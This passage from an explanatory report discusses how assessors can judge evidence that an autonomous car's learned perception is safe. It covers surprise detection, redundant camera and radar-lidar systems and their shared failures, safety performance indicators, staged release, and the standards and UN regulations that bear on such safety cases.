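Choosing how large an error counts as a surprise is difficult. A car that tracks 50 objects and checks each one ten times a second makes 1.8 million comparisons an hour. If errors follow a bell curve, a limit of three times the typical error would produce nearly 5,000 false surprises an hour. A limit of five times would produce about one, but a pedestrian could be 5.5 metres from the predicted position without counting as a surprise. Requiring three large errors in a row would cut false surprises at the lower limit to about one in 28 hours, if successive errors were independent. Waiting for the two extra checks would take a fifth of a second, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres.

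The method also works only when something contradicts the model's prediction. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a systemic fault, such as blindness to red cars, would cause no surprise, because the car would neither predict nor detect any. A rare miss can go unnoticed in the same way. If a child steps out from behind a parked van and the detector misses the child from the start, the child appears in neither the model's prediction nor the camera's output.

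For hidden places, they suggest adding "ghosts" to the model, objects that might be there, so that the planner leaves room for them. The car would then approach the van more carefully. But once the camera has a clear view and the detector finds nobody, the ghost is removed, even if the detector has missed a real child.

In 2020 the proposal was only a concept, with no mathematics or case study. An assessor should ask for an experiment that its designers suggested, in which engineers inject perception errors in simulation and count how many cause a surprise. If the car detected all of 300 injected errors, it would probably detect at least 99% of errors of that kind. The method would be most likely to detect that perception had missed a child if another kind of sensor had detected the child.

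### Two perception systems instead of one

Mobileye has proposed building one perception system from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar, each complete enough to drive the car. The company argues that this greatly reduces the testing each system needs.

Suppose each system has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in

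10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours

By the rule of three, showing that a single system fails at most once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. Showing directly that the pair fails together at most once in 100 million hours would take 300 million. The calculation is slightly pessimistic, since two failures in the same hour need not happen at the same moment.

The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If 1% of each system's failures happen in situations where both fail, the pair fails together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as the calculation predicts. Independent failures that happen to coincide add very little to that rate.

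To support the original figure, the developer would have to show that radar and lidar also fail in no more than one in 10,000 of the camera system's failures. By the rule of three, this means examining 30,000 camera failures without finding a shared one. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 300 million hours, the same amount of testing that the second system was supposed to make unnecessary.

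The developer can support a more modest claim. If none of 300 camera failures is shared, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of camera failures are. Collecting 300 failures takes 3 million hours, or 90 million miles at 30 miles per hour, and supports a claim of at most about one shared failure in a million hours. Human drivers have about one death in 3 million hours at that speed, so this rate would be good enough only if most shared failures caused no deaths.

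Shared failures are also the hardest to notice. When only one system misses a pedestrian, the software can log the disagreement, but when both miss the same person, there is no disagreement to log. To find such cases, the developer needs a third source, such as people who label a sample of recordings, or later images taken when the car was closer.

Two systems can fail together even if they have no part in common. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 hours, and half of its failures happen in heavy rain, which falls in 1% of hours. Each system then fails once in 200 rainy hours. If their failures are independent within those hours, both fail once in 40,000 rainy hours, or once in 4 million hours overall. This is 25 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification,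 and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Cameras and radar have different physical weaknesses. Low sun dazzles a camera but does not affect radar. Jha and colleagues consider independence plausible for sensors that use different phenomena, but not for several networks that interpret the same sensor. The software behind different sensors can still share a weakness if, for instance, the developer trained both systems on data from before electric scooters appeared.

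The car also needs a rule for when the two systems disagree. If it brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If it brakes only when both detect one, it loses most of the protection against missed pedestrians.

Redundancy is good engineering, and an assessor should credit it for the independence that the developer has measured. In the example with 1% shared failures, the second system makes dangerous failures 100 times rarer, not 10,000 times.

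### Restricting the car and watching for warning signs

A narrower ODD makes perception easier in ways that an assessor can calculate. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and 34 metres from 45, not counting reaction time. At the lower speed, the car can still stop in time if the detector finds a pedestrian at less than a third of the distance. A narrower ODD also has fewer situations to test. Allowing five variants of each of four conditions instead of ten, for example, reduces the number of combinations from 10,000 to 625.

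The car then has to stay within these limits. It can avoid mountain roads using only a map and its position, but it must again rely on perception to recognise when fog has become too thick. An assessor should therefore ask how the car detects each limit and what it does after crossing one.

After release, the developer can track safety performance indicators. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses this term for a measurement with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. The claim might be that the software loses track of a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. If the measured rate rises above the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to act, even if nobody has been hurt.

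Such indicators give earlier warnings than crashes because the events they count are more common. A fleet with a million pedestrian encounters a week would be allowed 100 such losses, or about 14 a day. If an update doubled the rate, the daily count would rise to about 29. That would almost never happen by chance, so engineers could notice the change within a day. If injury crashes doubled from three a week, confirming the increase could take many weeks.

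An indicator can only count what someone detects. If the car recognised a pedestrian at 10 metres, software can work back from that detection to check whether it should have done so at 40, but it has nothing to work back from if the car never detected the pedestrian. The developer also has to show that the indicator is related to harm. Otherwise, engineers may improve the number without making the car safer.

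Staged release limits the harm a new network can do while the developer gathers evidence about it. Before the network controls any car, the developer can run it in the background and compare its output with the current network's. As with two sensor systems, this comparison reveals disagreements but misses errors that both networks make. A few cars can then use the new network, and the assessor can ask the developer to state in advance which indicator results would stop the expansion. The case that those first cars are safe enough still depends on the prior confidence needed for bootstrapping.

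### What standards and regulations require

The table lists six documents that describe how to assemble this evidence for a learned component. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

| Document | Date | Main requirement for learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case that covers training data and learned behaviour, with safety performance indicators |
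| ISO 21448 | 2022 | A search for situations in which the system is unsafe although nothing is broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Safety requirements, data management and an assurance argument for AI in road vehicles |
| AMLAS | 2021 | A six-stage method for building the safety case of a learned component |
| EASA concept paper | Second issue, 2024 | "Learning assurance" for data, training and testing |
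| United Nations rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | A safety management system, a safety case, several kinds of test and monitoring in service |

ISO 21448 deals most directly with the long tail. Developers who follow it reduce the known hazardous situations and argue that the unknown ones pose an acceptable risk. Road miles are an obvious source of evidence about the unknown situations, but they are only part of the argument.

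ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same thinking to the network itself and its data. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

AMLAS is a method from the University of York, not a standard. Its stages cover, in order, the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety case. The SMIRK braking system, with its detailed data requirements, followed this method. AMLAS helps find gaps in a developer's argument, but following every stage does not show that the detector fails rarely enough.

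EASA's guidance comes closest to the traditional approach to aircraft software. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data cover them, and justify expecting its performance to carry over to new inputs. The failure limits for the aircraft as a whole still apply. The 2024 issue covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not AI that acts without human oversight, so it offers no precedent for a driverless car. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal to turn its guidance into formal specifications.

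Only the United Nations rules are meant to become law. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies one of the two as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The other is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and is number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries have to bring the technical regulation into their own law, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

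Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). How much evidence they need is largely open. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The law firm Sidley also noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the January draft set no single performance figure.

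None of the six documents sets a number of miles or a maximum failure rate for a pedestrian detector. This is sensible, since the right figure depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and the streets where it drives. But it leaves the person reviewing the safety case to judge how much evidence is enough. Two developers could satisfy the same clause even if one has 300 million hours of evidence that its sensors are independent and the other only asserts this in a paragraph.

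The United Nations forum is preparing guidance to make such reviews more consistent. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft explains the requirements with examples and includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. Its drafters planned to refine it for a session in September 2026. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they begin an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology.
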